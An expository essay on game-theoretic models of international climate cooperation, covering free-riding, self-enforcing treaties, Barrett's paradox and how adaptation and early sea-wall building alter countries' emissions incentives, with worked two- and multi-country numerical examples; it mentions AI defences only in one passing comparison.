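# Does adaptation weaken the incentive to cut emissions? Game-theoretic climate models and their bearing on AI defences

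## Emissions cuts, adaptation and the incentive to free-ride

Countries can limit the harm that climate change does to them in two broad ways. They can cut their greenhouse gas emissions, which economists call mitigation, or they can adapt, which means reducing the damage that a given amount of warming does at home. Emissions cuts are a public good. When a country closes a coal-fired power station, less carbon dioxide enters the shared atmosphere, and climate damage falls slightly in every country, including those that did nothing. A sea wall is a private good, because it reduces flooding only for the country that builds it.

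Some adaptation also benefits other countries. For example, a drought-tolerant crop bred in one country will often grow in another. Game-theoretic models usually leave out such cases. *Adaptation and mitigation strategies against climate change* (Breton and Sbragia, 2025), a survey of these models, covers only measures that lower one country's damage and leave total emissions unchanged.

Countries need to adapt as well as cut emissions. Breton and Sbragia note that even if all emissions stopped tomorrow, carbon dioxide concentrations would take thousands of years to return to something like pre-industrial levels. The worry is that a country behind a good sea wall loses less from each further tonne of emissions, so it has less reason to pay for cutting its own, and countries without walls bear the result. Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques (2016), in *Climate Agreements in a Mitigation-Adaptation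 Game*, think this fear may be unwarranted. The models allow more than one answer, because adaptation can change how a country responds to others' cuts, while a wall built early can commit its owner to cutting less. A similar tension may arise between national defences against harmful AI systems and international limits on which systems anyone develops.

Countries cut too little even when nobody can adapt, though, so the place to start is a world without sea walls.

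### The emissions game

The basic model has N identical countries. Each chooses how much to emit, e, and gains B(e) from the production that causes those emissions. The gain rises with e, but each extra unit adds less than the last. Each country also suffers damage D(E), where E is the total emissions of all countries. Damage usually rises faster as E increases. A country's welfare is B(e) − D(E). Most versions cover a single period and treat damage as a result of that period's emissions, although real greenhouse gases accumulate over decades.

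A country acting alone asks whether one more unit is worth emitting. The unit brings in B′(e), the marginal benefit. It also raises total emissions by one unit, which costs the country D′(E), its own marginal damage. The country therefore goes on emitting until

B′(e) = D′(E).

When every country does this at once, each makes the best choice it can given what the others do. Game theorists call such a choice a best response, and a set of mutual best responses a Nash equilibrium.

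Now suppose the countries choose together and maximise their total welfare. The extra unit still brings B′(e) to the country that emits it, but it does damage of D′(E) in each of the N countries. At this joint optimum,

B′(e) = N·D′(E).

The gap between the two conditions is the free-rider problem. A country free-rides when it enjoys the cuts that others make while making few or none itself. Each country ignores half the damage it does when there are two identical countries, and 99.5 per cent of it when there are 200.

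A free-rider in the model still makes some cuts, because it counts the damage to itself. How much a real country would cut on this basis is an open empirical question. *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay for Itself?* (Bilal and Känzig, 2025) estimates the domestic cost of a ton of carbon at $226 for the United States and $216 for the European Union. At those costs, each would find it worthwhile to cut emissions by over 80 per cent whatever other countries did. Conventional damage estimates, which use local temperature shocks rather than the global ones Bilal and Känzig use, imply cuts about a tenth as large. If the new figures are right, free-riding is a much smaller problem among the largest economies than in the textbook account. It would remain a problem among small countries, which each bear only a small share of the damage.

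Countries also react to one another. Suppose the others cut their emissions. The total falls, and because damage accelerates with the total, the marginal damage D′(E) falls too. A country that had balanced benefit against damage now finds that one more unit costs it less than the unit brings in, so it emits more. It stops before it has cancelled the others' cut, because its marginal benefit shrinks as it expands and marginal damage climbs back up. Differentiating B′(e) = D′(E) gives the size of the reaction. For each unit that the others add, the country changes its own emissions by

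−D″ / (D″ − B″),

where D″ measures how quickly marginal damage rises and B″, which is negative, how quickly marginal benefit falls. The result lies between 0 and −1. Best responses slope down, and economists say that the countries' emissions cuts are strategic substitutes: more by one leads another to do less.

Leakage is the rise in emissions abroad that follows a cut at home. In policy debate the word often means factories moving to countries with laxer rules, but the basic game leaves out trade, so leakage comes entirely from the curvature of the damage function. If damage rose in a straight line, D″ would be zero and no country would react to the others.

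### Two countries, worked through

A numerical example makes the incentives easier to see. Let there be two countries, A and B, each with welfare

e(2 − e) − γE², with γ = 1/4.

Breton and Sbragia use this quadratic form, with units chosen so that each country's emissions lie between 0 and 1. The parameter γ is the weight on climate damage. The numbers illustrate the logic and are not estimates for real countries.

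The marginal benefit is 2 − 2e and the marginal damage is 2γE, or E/2. A country that ignored the climate would emit 1, where the marginal benefit falls to zero. If both countries did so, each would have zero welfare.

Acting alone, each country sets 2 − 2e equal to E/2. Both emit the same amount, so E is 2e and the condition becomes 2 − 2e = e, which gives emissions of 0.667 each. Each country's benefit is 0.889 and its damage is 0.444, leaving welfare of 0.444.

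At the joint optimum, the countries count the damage to both of them, so 2 − 2e = 2e and each emits 0.5. Each country's welfare is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

Suppose B keeps its emissions at 0.5 and A chooses the level that is best for itself. A's condition is now 2 − 2e = (e + 0.5)/2, which gives e = 0.7. A earns 0.55, while B's payoff drops to 0.39, less than it would have earned if the two had never tried to cooperate.

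| Outcome | A emits | B emits | Total | A's welfare | B's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ignore the climate | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each acts alone | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Joint optimum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A cheats on the optimum | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

A's best response to any choice by B is 0.8 minus one fifth of B's emissions, so the slope is −0.2. The last row of the table can therefore also be read as the result of a voluntary cut by B. Suppose that B, starting from the row where each acts alone, cuts its emissions from 0.667 to 0.5 out of conscience. A responds by raising its own from 0.667 to 0.7, which offsets a fifth of B's cut. B bears the burden of the cut and ends up worse off, while A gets most of the benefit.

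Repetition can help sustain cooperation. Suppose A and B play the same game every year, and each threatens to return to 0.667 permanently after a single breach. A country that cheats then gains 0.05 once but loses about 0.056 in every later year, so cheating is not worthwhile if it gives next year's welfare at least 47 per cent of the weight of this year's. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, describes the general result that sufficiently patient countries can sustain full cooperation with punishments this harsh. But the threat is hard to believe, because after a breach both countries would do better to forgive and start again.

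### When a treaty is stable

No outside authority can force a state to comply with a treaty. Barrett (1995) points out in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, that an injured country can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can compel the offender to appear or to accept a penalty. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members stay because it is in their interest to.

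Economists use a two-stage model to test whether a climate treaty is stable. Countries first decide whether to join. Members then choose the emissions that maximise their combined welfare, while each outsider chooses the emissions that maximise its own. The treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

A country that cheats on a treaty benefits because its partners keep their promises until they notice, as Harstad explains. A country that leaves does so openly, before anyone has chosen emissions, so the remaining members plan accordingly. In the two-country example, a country earns 0.5 as a member, 0.55 if it cheats and 0.444 if it leaves, which dissolves the treaty. Neither country gains by leaving, so the treaty is stable, provided both carry it out.

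With a third identical country and γ still 1/4, each country emits 0.571 without a treaty and has welfare of 0.082. If all three cooperate, each emits 0.308 and has welfare of 0.308. But a country that leaves this treaty emits 0.667 and raises its welfare to 0.444. The remaining two, which now take only two countries' welfare into account, emit 0.333 each. Their welfare falls to 0.111 each, but they keep cooperating because they would get only 0.082 without a treaty. The stable treaty therefore has two members, and the country outside it has four times the welfare of either member.

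With four countries, no treaty of any size is stable, not even one between two countries. The two members would each cut emissions from 0.5 to 0.2, but the two outsiders would each raise theirs from 0.5 to 0.6, offsetting a third of the members' cuts. Each member's welfare would be −0.28, compared with −0.25 without a treaty. (Welfare is negative because four countries' emissions now do more damage than production is worth.)

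Leakage worsens the problem but is not its root cause. Barrett's report uses an example with ten identical countries in which damage rises linearly with emissions, so countries outside a treaty do not react to what members do. Each unit that any country cuts is worth 10 to every country, and cutting q units costs a country q²/8. A country acting alone cuts 40 units. In a treaty with k members, each member cuts 40k units.

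| Members | Cut by each member | Net benefit to a member | Net benefit to an outsider | All ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A treaty lasts only if no member would gain by leaving. A member of a four-country treaty gets 5,600 but would get 6,200 by leaving. A member of a three-country treaty gets 4,600 either way, and Barrett assumes that a country in that position joins. The treaty can therefore have at most three members. It raises the ten countries' total from 38,000 to 57,200, about 12 per cent of the way to the total under full cooperation.

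Even a three-member treaty holds together only because the others cut less when one country leaves. The leaver saves 1,600 in costs and loses exactly 1,600 because total cuts are smaller. In a ten-member treaty, the leaver saves 19,800 and loses only 7,200. Each member has to cut more in a bigger treaty, and the remaining members' response to a departure does not grow as fast. They could deter departures by cutting much less, but that would hurt them too, and the model allows only punishments that members would want to carry out.

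The early literature reaches similarly pessimistic conclusions. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Breton and Sbragia summarise the standard result as a coalition of two or three members, however many countries there are, when members and outsiders all choose at the same time. If damage is curved as in the running example, the limit is two. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, attribute the small numbers to free-riding incentives, which leakage strengthens.

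Carraro and Siniscalco found that the coalition can grow if its members use their gains from cooperation to pay other countries to join. However, this requires some countries to commit themselves to the arrangement, which sovereign states find hard to do.

### Members that move first

The number of signatories can change if treaty members fix their emissions before the outsiders choose. Members then emit more, because they know outsiders will respond by emitting less. In the three-country example, a pair that moves first emits 0.415 each instead of 0.333. The outsider cuts its emissions from 0.667 to 0.634, and its welfare falls from 0.444 to 0.331. The pair do slightly better than before, at 0.122 each. Staying outside is still better than the 0.308 each country would get in a treaty of all three, but only just. If γ doubles to 1/2, the outsider would get 0.159, less than the 0.182 a member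 of the full treaty gets, so all three sign.

Finus, Furini and Rohrer show in *The Efficacy of International Environmental Agreements when Adaptation Matters* that whenever emissions cuts are strategic substitutes, stable treaties are larger if members lead. Barrett (1994) had already found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that leadership could produce stable treaties of any size, from two countries to all of them, depending on the costs and benefits of cutting emissions.

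This can be good news with three countries, but it mostly isn't with many. Barrett found that large treaties hold only where full cooperation would achieve little more than countries achieve by acting alone, while few countries sign where cooperation would achieve a lot. This is known as the paradox of cooperation. When the gains from cooperation are large, a member has to do far more than an outsider, so it saves a great deal by leaving. Countries have no strong reason to leave when the gains are small, because membership then costs little. Barrett's 1994 paper also contains a model in which the game repeats without end and countries can renegotiate after a breach. Treaties still do little in that model when many countries share the resource.

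A long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence that a treaty works. About 150 countries signed the climate convention at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, but Barrett's FAO report raised the possibility that such agreements merely write down what their members would have done anyway.

The case for the paradox rested largely on simulations for three decades, until Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2024) derived it analytically in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*. Barrett's finding that large treaties can be stable is less secure. Rubio and Ulph (2006), in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, observe that he obtained it numerically, from a model that allowed emissions to fall below zero. According to *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* (2013), if every country's emissions must stay above zero in the basic model, a stable treaty has at most three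 members, even when those members move first.

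## Adaptation chosen alongside or after emissions

Now let each country build sea walls as well as cut emissions. Its damage becomes D(E, a), where a is its own level of adaptation, and adapting costs it C(a). Its welfare is

B(e) − D(E, a) − C(a).

More adaptation reduces damage, but each further unit usually prevents less damage than the last and costs more. Subscripts show rates of change, so D_E is the marginal damage from emissions and D_Ea is the change in that marginal damage as adaptation rises. Most models assume that D_Ea is negative, meaning that an extra tonne of emissions does less damage to a well-protected country than to an exposed one. Breton and Sbragia consider this assumption reasonable for climate change.

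A country adapts until one more unit of adaptation saves only as much damage as it costs:

−D_a(E, a) = C′(a).

Other countries affect this condition only through total emissions, so two otherwise identical countries adapt equally even if one emits far more than the other. The same rule holds at the joint optimum, because a country's adaptation doesn't benefit anyone else. The conditions for emissions keep their earlier form, with D_E(E, a) as the marginal damage.

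### Why adapting later changes nothing

A country might choose emissions and adaptation together, or it might emit first and build its walls once it sees the total. Waiting seems to complicate the choice of emissions, because the country knows that whatever it emits now will change how much it builds later. Suppose one more unit of emissions would lead it to raise adaptation by a′(E). The unit changes its welfare by

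B′(e) − D_E − (D_a + C′)·a′(E).

The term in brackets is zero because the country will adapt to the point where the saving equals the cost. That leaves B′(e) = D_E, the same condition as when the country chooses emissions and adaptation together. This is an example of the envelope theorem. A country also cannot gain by influencing the walls that others build later, since those walls do not affect its welfare. Bayramoglu and colleagues prove that the two timings also give the same result when some countries have signed a treaty and others have not.

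The equivalence fails if countries build before they choose emissions, because a finished wall changes how much its owner will want to emit.

### The two countries with sea walls

In the running example, let each country's welfare be

e(2 − e) − γ(E − a)² − δa², with γ = δ = 1/4.

One unit of adaptation cancels one unit of emissions, but only for the country that pays for it. The parameter δ sets how expensive adaptation is. At these values, each country chooses a = E/2, which protects it against half of total emissions. Its marginal damage is then E/4, half of what it would be without adaptation.

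Acting alone, each country sets 2 − 2e equal to E/4 and emits 0.8. At the joint optimum, the countries count the damage to both, so 2 − 2e = E/2 and each emits 0.667.

| Outcome | Each emits | Each adapts | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation, each acts alone | 0.667 | – | 0.444 |
| No adaptation, joint optimum | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| Adaptation, each acts alone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Adaptation, joint optimum | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

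When protection is available and the two countries act alone, emissions rise by a fifth, yet both countries are better off. Emissions also rise at the joint optimum, so higher emissions alone do not show that something has gone wrong. Each tonne does less harm when countries are protected, so it makes sense to emit more.

The gain from cooperation falls by about half, from 0.056 to 0.027 per country. The gain from cheating also halves, since A now gains 0.025 instead of 0.05 by doing what is best for itself while B keeps to 0.667. These changes nearly cancel in the repeated game, where cheating is now unprofitable if a country gives next year's welfare at least 48 per cent of the weight of this year's, up from 47 per cent.

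These results arise because a country that adapts optimally bears damage and adaptation costs totalling E²/8, compared with damage of E²/4 without adaptation. The option to adapt therefore has the same effect on behaviour as halving the weight on climate damage.

With the same parameters but eight or more identical countries, adaptation makes everyone worse off. With ten countries, each emits 0.286 if none can adapt and 0.444 if all can, and welfare falls from −1.55 to −1.78. Every country adapts because it is better off doing so whatever the others do, but each then emits more and ignores the nine tenths of the damage that falls on the others. This result depends on the functional form. When Bayramoglu and colleagues ran simulations with other damage functions, countries acting alone had higher total welfare with adaptation in every run.

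### Cheaper adaptation, higher emissions

If adaptation raises emissions, cheaper adaptation should raise them further. In the two-country example, cutting the cost of adaptation to a third (δ = 1/12) raises each country's emissions from 0.8 to 0.889. If adaptation were free, each country would emit 1, the same as if it ignored the climate.

This need not contradict the common claim that adaptation and mitigation are complementary, because a plan can include two measures even though more of one reduces the need for the other. *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2013), for instance, calls them "complements rather than substitutes" after finding that the best plan in its model of the climate and the economy spends early on mitigation and then heavily on adaptation a few decades later.

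In *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?*, Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2013) distinguish two meanings of "complements". Adaptation and mitigation are complements in the everyday sense, because it is usually best to use both and worse expected damage calls for more of both. In the narrower sense economists use, they are complements if a country would do more of both when cutting emissions became cheaper. Ingham and colleagues find that this is generally false, because a country that cuts more has less damage left to guard against and so adapts less.

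Cheaper adaptation raises emissions for the same reason. When the price falls, a country buys more adaptation. If D_Ea is negative, the extra protection lowers the damage from its next tonne of emissions, so the country emits more until the marginal benefit of emitting falls to the same level. Breton and Sbragia report that this result holds for a single planner, for countries that cooperate and for countries that act alone. It also holds over two periods, even when the severity of the damage is uncertain.

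Ingham and colleagues found one exception, when mitigation lowers the cost of adapting later. Furini and Bosello (2020), in *Accounting for adaptation and its effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements*, explain why this might happen. Adaptation may be harder to carry out when the climate changes quickly, so cutting emissions gives countries more time to adapt. Emission cuts then reduce the need for adaptation by limiting damage, but encourage it by lowering its cost. If the second effect is larger, cheaper mitigation leads a country to do more of both.

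Buob and Stephan (2011), in *To mitigate or to adapt*, study a game in which this link between pollution and the cost of adapting decides who does what. Regions choose their emissions cuts in the first period and their adaptation in the second, when the cuts start to pay off. Each has a limited budget and cares about both consumption and environmental quality. Suppose first that the cost of adapting does not depend on pollution. A region then uses only one of the two measures, whichever is cheaper at the margin. If pollution makes adaptation more expensive, there are four possible outcomes:

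- the region does nothing
- it only cuts emissions
- it only adapts
- it does both

Buob and Stephan find that a region's choice of measures depends on its income and the initial state of the environment. High-income regions both cut emissions and adapt, while low-income regions only cut emissions. Corner solutions, in which a region uses only one measure, come from treating the two as perfect substitutes whose unit costs do not rise with use. In the running example, each extra unit costs more than the last, so every country does some of each.

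### How adaptation changes reactions

Without adaptation, other countries emit more when one country cuts its emissions. *Optimal response functions in global pollution problems can be upward-sloping* (Ebert and Welsch, 2011) showed that adaptation can lead them to cut their emissions too.

Suppose total emissions rise by one unit. Differentiating the condition for adaptation shows that a country raises its adaptation by

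−D_Ea / (D_aa + C″),

which is positive because D_Ea is negative. Its marginal damage now changes for two reasons. The extra emissions raise it directly, by D_EE. The extra adaptation lowers it, by (D_Ea)²/(D_aa + C″). The net change is

υ = D_EE − (D_Ea)² / (D_aa + C″).

This curvature term, υ, measures how fast marginal damage rises with emissions once adaptation has adjusted. It takes the place of D″ in the earlier formula for a country's reaction. For each unit that others add, the country changes its own emissions by

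−υ / (υ − B″).

If υ is positive, the result lies between 0 and −1 and there is leakage, as before. If υ is negative, the result is positive and the countries' cuts are strategic complements, meaning that when one cuts, the other cuts too.

The papers call υ "vulnerability". Ebert and Welsch (2011) use the name in *Adaptation and Mitigation in Global Pollution Problems* because υ is large when a country is sensitive to pollution and has little capacity to adapt. Their version of υ has no C″ because they measure adaptation by the money spent on it, since dikes, relocated buildings and new crops have no common physical unit. The name can mislead because υ describes the shape of damage, not its size, so a country can suffer badly from climate change and still have a negative υ.

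In the running example, D_EE, D_aa and C″ are all 1/2 and D_Ea is −1/2, so υ is 1/4, compared with a D″ of 1/2 without adaptation. Since B″ is −2, adaptation changes the slope of the best response from −1/5 to −1/9. If country B cuts its emissions from 0.8 to 0.667 out of conscience, country A raises its emissions only from 0.8 to 0.815. Adaptation makes both countries emit more but leaves each less inclined to undo the other's cuts.

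### When a cut prompts a cut

The reaction changes direction if each unit of adaptation takes a fixed amount off the harm done by every unit of emissions, rather than cancelling one unit of emissions as in the earlier version. To model this, let damage be γ(ρ − a)E and let adaptation cost δa², with γ = 1/2, δ = 1/4 and ρ = 2.4.

With this formula, D_EE and D_aa are zero, D_Ea is −1/2, and C″ is 1/2. The curvature term is −1/2, and the slope of the best response is +1/3. Acting alone, each country emits 0.8 and adapts 1.6.

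Suppose B cuts its emissions from 0.8 to 0.65. Total emissions fall, so A has less to protect itself against and spends less on adaptation. With less protection, A suffers more damage from each tonne it emits, so it cuts its own emissions from 0.8 to 0.75. The usual cause of leakage is absent because damage rises linearly with emissions for any given level of adaptation.

A modest voluntary cut by B raises its own welfare from −0.320 to −0.313 and A's to −0.253, whereas in the game without adaptation B lost by making one. Eisenack and Kähler (2016), in *Adaptation to climate change can support unilateral emission reductions*, use this kind of response to argue for unilateral leadership, and Bayramoglu and colleagues argue that it could make treaties larger.

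Adaptation can raise emissions even when υ is negative. In this example, each country would emit 0.4 if neither could adapt, but emits 0.8 when both can. Each spends 0.64 on adaptation and ends up no better off, with welfare of −0.32 either way. The slope measures how a country responds to a change in the other's emissions, not how much both emit to begin with. Bayramoglu and colleagues prove that, for a given set of treaty members, countries always cut less when they can adapt, whichever way their responses slope.

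Matching also works in both directions. A country that follows its neighbour's cuts will follow its neighbour's increases.

### When only one country gets better at adapting

In the examples so far, both countries have the same walls. Ebert and Welsch ask what happens when only one of two countries changes, whether its emissions become more productive, it becomes more sensitive to pollution, or its adaptation becomes more effective. The table gives their results for countries that act alone and have a positive υ.

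| Change in one country | Its emissions | The other's emissions | Total emissions | Its welfare | The other's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More productive emissions | Up | Down | Up | Up | Down |
| Greater sensitivity | Down | Up | Down | Down | Up |
| More effective adaptation | Up | Down | Up | Up | Down |

Better adaptation in one country therefore harms the other. In the running example, suppose A can adapt and B cannot. A emits 0.818 and B emits 0.636, for a total of 1.455, compared with 1.333 when neither could adapt. A's welfare rises from 0.444 to 0.702, while B's falls from 0.444 to 0.339. B cuts its emissions slightly in response to the higher total.

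The two countries' combined welfare rises in that case, but it can fall in others. If the weight on damage is four times as large (γ = 1) and A can adapt for free, A emits 1 and suffers no damage, while B stops emitting and still suffers damage. A's welfare is then 1 and B's is −1, so their combined welfare drops from 0.222 to zero.

If the countries instead choose emissions to maximise their total welfare, better adaptation in one of them always raises that total and leads both to emit more. Ebert and Welsch could not determine in general which country gains, so even under full cooperation a country may lose when its neighbour adapts better.

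If υ is negative in the country whose adaptation has not changed, that country responds to its neighbour's higher emissions by raising its own. Ebert and Welsch conclude that more effective adaptation in one country raises global emissions whether the countries' cuts are substitutes or complements, and they doubt that policymakers who promote such adaptation know this.

### Could υ be negative in practice?

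The sign of υ often follows from the damage formula a modeller picks, which they can do without evidence about floods or harvests. If damage is convex in emissions and adaptation taken together, (D_Ea)² can be no larger than D_EE·D_aa, and υ cannot be negative. Treating adaptation as cancelled emissions, as in (E − a)², therefore guarantees leakage, while writing damage as (ρ − a)E guarantees matching.

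A negative υ means that each further tonne of emissions harms a country less than the last, provided the country adapts as well as it can. Some damages might behave like this. A storm-warning system reduces the harm from every storm, so it is worth more when storms are frequent. If total harm is otherwise proportional to the number of storms, and a better system does not cost much more, υ could be negative. Relocation might also make υ negative, because a coastal town loses more and more as the sea rises until it moves inland, after which a further rise does it little harm. Bayramoglu and colleagues connect the idea to work from the 1970s, which showed that damage from pollution need not be convex when its victims can protect themselves.

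A country's total damage, however, combines the effects of storms, heat, drought and much else across many towns. Further sea-level rise may no longer matter to one town while the next is only starting to flood. For υ to be negative nationally, damage has to rise at a nearly constant rate, and adaptation has to reduce marginal damage a great deal without its costs rising or its returns diminishing quickly. Breton and Sbragia suspect that this combination is rare. They also point out that Bayramoglu and colleagues offer no intuition for the damage functions or parameter values behind their optimistic results, which require every country to have a strongly negative υ.

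There are also reasons to think adaptation becomes less effective as the climate gets worse. Furini and Bosello give the example of flood defences, which can fail when floods are too high or too frequent, and then make the flooding worse by trapping the water. Hospitals work better when they are not overcrowded, and firefighters can do more about a few forest fires than about many. Furini and Bosello call these examples speculative, but they think the pattern is the usual one. When they include it in a model, upward-sloping responses become less likely. In that model, one country's emissions cut both reduces the damage to other countries and makes their adaptation work better, which strengthens the incentive to free-ride.

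Good estimates of υ would help, but the models that might supply them have weaknesses. Hope, Klein and Benzie's *Scoping study modelling the interaction between mitigation and adaptation for decision making* identifies problems with how the main economic models of climate change represent adaptation and quantify damage, and υ depends on both.

Even a negative υ may be too small to matter. In the matching example, υ stays negative however expensive adaptation becomes, but the response shrinks quickly as the cost rises. If adaptation cost twenty times as much (δ = 5), the slope would fall from 1/3 to about 0.013. If one country then cut its emissions by 100 tonnes, its neighbour would cut its own by about 1.3 tonnes.

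## Adaptation chosen first, as a commitment

Governments sometimes have to build climate defences before they know how much the world will emit. A sea dike takes years to plan and then stands for decades, during which all countries keep deciding how much to emit. Models of early adaptation therefore have two stages. Countries first build defences, which they cannot undo, and then choose their emissions knowing what the others have built.

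Zehaie's doctoral thesis, *Environmental Policy and the Properties of Environmental Damages* (2005), showed that choosing adaptation before emissions cuts gives countries another reason to adapt. A country behind a high sea wall has less to fear from emissions, so other countries can see that it will cut less. They suffer from its emissions and cut more to compensate. The wall therefore keeps out the water and also shifts some of the work of cutting emissions onto other countries.

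### The two-stage derivation

Economists solve such a game backwards, starting with emissions. Countries A and B have finished their walls, and each emits until B′(e) = D_E(E, a), as before. Suppose A's wall had been one unit higher. Its marginal damage would be lower, so it would emit more. B's wall would be no higher, so the extra emissions would raise B's marginal damage and B would cut. For each unit that A adds, B changes its emissions by

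−D_EE / (D_EE − B″).

This formula contains D_EE instead of the curvature term υ because B can no longer adjust its wall. In the running example, B's response is −1/5, the same as without adaptation. It would be −1/9 if B could still adapt.

Now go back to the first stage. A knows how emissions will respond, so it counts four effects of one more unit of wall:

−D_a − C′(a) + (B′ − D_E)·∂e_A/∂a_A − D_E·∂e_B/∂a_A.

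The first two are the damage the wall prevents and its cost. The third is the effect of A's own higher emissions, which is zero because A will choose those emissions optimally. The fourth is new. B's emissions fall when A builds, so ∂e_B/∂a_A is negative and the whole term is a gain to A. A keeps building until

−D_a − D_E·∂e_B/∂a_A = C′(a).

This is the ordinary rule for adaptation except for the second term, which leads A to build past the point where the last unit of wall prevents enough damage to cover its cost.

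The strategy works only if B believes that the wall will stay. In *Adaptation, Mitigation and Risk-Taking in Climate Policy*, Auerswald, Konrad and Thum (2011) point out that heavy spending on adaptation is credible because it is largely irreversible, but a promise to build little is rarely credible because a country can always build more later.

### The running example with walls first

With γ = δ = 1/4, one extra unit of adaptation by A raises A's emissions by 5/24 and lowers B's by 1/24, so total emissions rise by 1/6. A unit of adaptation prevents as much damage as a unit of emissions causes, so B's cut makes adaptation about 4 per cent more valuable to A than the damage it prevents directly.

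If only A builds early and B adapts later, A's welfare rises from 0.64 to 0.64005 and B's falls to 0.6392. A's gain is too small to persuade a government to build early. But if both have to build early, each has the same small incentive to overbuild, and each country's welfare falls from 0.64 to 0.6385. Each adapts 0.820 and emits 0.803, whereas both figures are 0.8 when adaptation has no strategic role.

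The loss is tiny here because B barely responds to A's wall. It grows if damage accelerates faster or if there are more countries to respond. In the table, "late" adaptation means adaptation chosen together with emissions or after them. The last column compares the loss with each country's gain from moving from late adaptation without cooperation to the joint optimum.

| Case | Emissions, late | Emissions, early | Welfare, late | Welfare, early | Loss as share of gain from cooperation |
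|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two countries, γ = 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.803 | 0.64 | 0.6385 | 5% |
| Two countries, γ = 1 | 0.714 | 0.76 | 0.510 | 0.475 | 77% |
| Ten countries, γ = 1/4 | 0.444 | 0.464 | −1.78 | −1.99 | 11% |

When γ is 1, an extra unit of wall in A lowers B's emissions by a third of a unit rather than 1/24. With ten countries, each neighbour responds only slightly, but the nine together cut emissions by about 0.16 of a unit. If damage rises linearly with emissions for any given wall, D_EE is zero, so the other countries do not respond and no country has a strategic reason to build.

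In all these cases, other countries only partly make up for the cuts that the early adapter fails to make, so early adaptation raises total emissions. Auerswald and colleagues describe an exception, in a model where damage is uncertain and governments dislike risk. When other countries cut less, a country becomes poorer in effect, which may make it less willing to gamble on the climate. If this aversion is strong enough, the country increases its own cuts by more than the others reduced theirs. Early adaptation in one country then lowers global emissions but leaves its neighbour worse off. Auerswald and colleagues prove that a response this strong can occur only when the countries differ.

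### Agreeing on emissions but not on walls

Zehaie argued that the obvious remedy, an agreement between the two countries on emissions, could backfire. Countries that cooperate make larger cuts, so each has more to gain by shifting cuts onto its partner, which it can do by building a wall early. In Zehaie's model, the strategic gains from building are largest when countries coordinate their emissions but choose their walls separately. Breton and Sbragia report that adaptation is then higher than under either full cooperation or no cooperation. Zehaie later concluded that cooperating only on emissions may worsen the environment.

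This does not happen in the running example. Suppose A and B build their walls separately, knowing they will then choose emissions to maximise their combined welfare. Both benefit equally from production, so the best plan always has them emit equal amounts, whoever has the higher wall. An extra unit of wall in A raises each country's emissions by 1/8. A gains from its own extra production and loses from the higher total emissions, and the two effects cancel. Neither country therefore has a strategic reason to overbuild, so each adapts 0.667 and emits 0.667, which is the joint optimum.

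Zehaie's conclusion therefore depends on how the countries divide their joint cuts. In the thesis, a country that protects itself takes on a smaller share of them, and its partner a larger one. Zehaie describes this as influencing a cooperative or bargaining outcome. This is plausible in negotiations, where a country that doesn't much mind if the talks fail can hold out for an easier target, but it doesn't follow from cooperation alone.

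An agreement that divides emissions unequally can still leave them lower than no agreement would. Suppose the countries choose the total that is best for them jointly, but let the better-protected one emit more than its partner by a quarter of the difference between their walls, the same margin as when they act alone. Each then builds 0.769 and emits 0.692. Both figures are above the joint optimum, so the agreement loses some of its value, but emissions are still well below the 0.803 that the countries reach without one. An agreement would raise emissions above 0.803 only if each extra unit of wall widened the gap between the countries' emissions by more than two units, over eight times as much as when they act alone.

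Differences between countries can also distort investment in adaptation, even if the agreement divides emissions efficiently. The country that suffers less from an extra tonne of emissions would prefer a higher total than the agreement sets, and can push the total up by overinvesting in adaptation. The more exposed country has a reason to underinvest. Zehaie expects technologically advanced countries, which can protect themselves cheaply, to shift emission cuts onto less advanced ones. The thesis suggests that this may help explain why the cuts agreed in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, were so small, since the protocol did not cover adaptation. That is a conjecture, and there are simpler explanations, including the ordinary free-riding that occurs even without adaptation.

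### Poor technology as a second commitment

A country can also commit itself to small cuts by failing to prepare for large ones. If it neglects its power grid, for instance, replacing coal with wind and solar power will be expensive, and other countries will expect it to make only small cuts. *Investment and Adaptation as Commitment Devices in Climate Politics* (Heuson, Peters and colleagues, 2013) combines this strategy with early adaptation. Each of two countries first invests in technology that makes emissions cuts cheaper, then chooses its adaptation and cuts, in either order.

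Both countries underinvest whichever order applies. Investing a little less raises a country's cost of cutting emissions, so it cuts less. Its neighbour cuts more, but not enough to make up the difference, so total cuts fall.

Heuson and colleagues find that a poor grid and a high wall reinforce each other as ways of committing to small cuts when the countries are sufficiently similar. This was not obvious, because a country already committed through a poor grid might have had nothing more to gain from a high wall. If adaptation comes before emissions cuts, both countries build higher walls and plan smaller cuts. Technology that makes cuts cheaper is then worth less to them, so they invest less in it, and total cuts fall further. When the countries are very different, adapting first can either raise or lower investment in the technology.

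Underinvestment is the weaker of the two commitments because, as Auerswald and colleagues argue, a country with a poor grid can improve it later. Heuson and colleagues rule this out by assuming that investment is irreversible within a single round of the game. That assumption is partly supported by how long infrastructure takes to build. A government without transmission lines cannot get them within a year, though it can expand its grid considerably over several decades.

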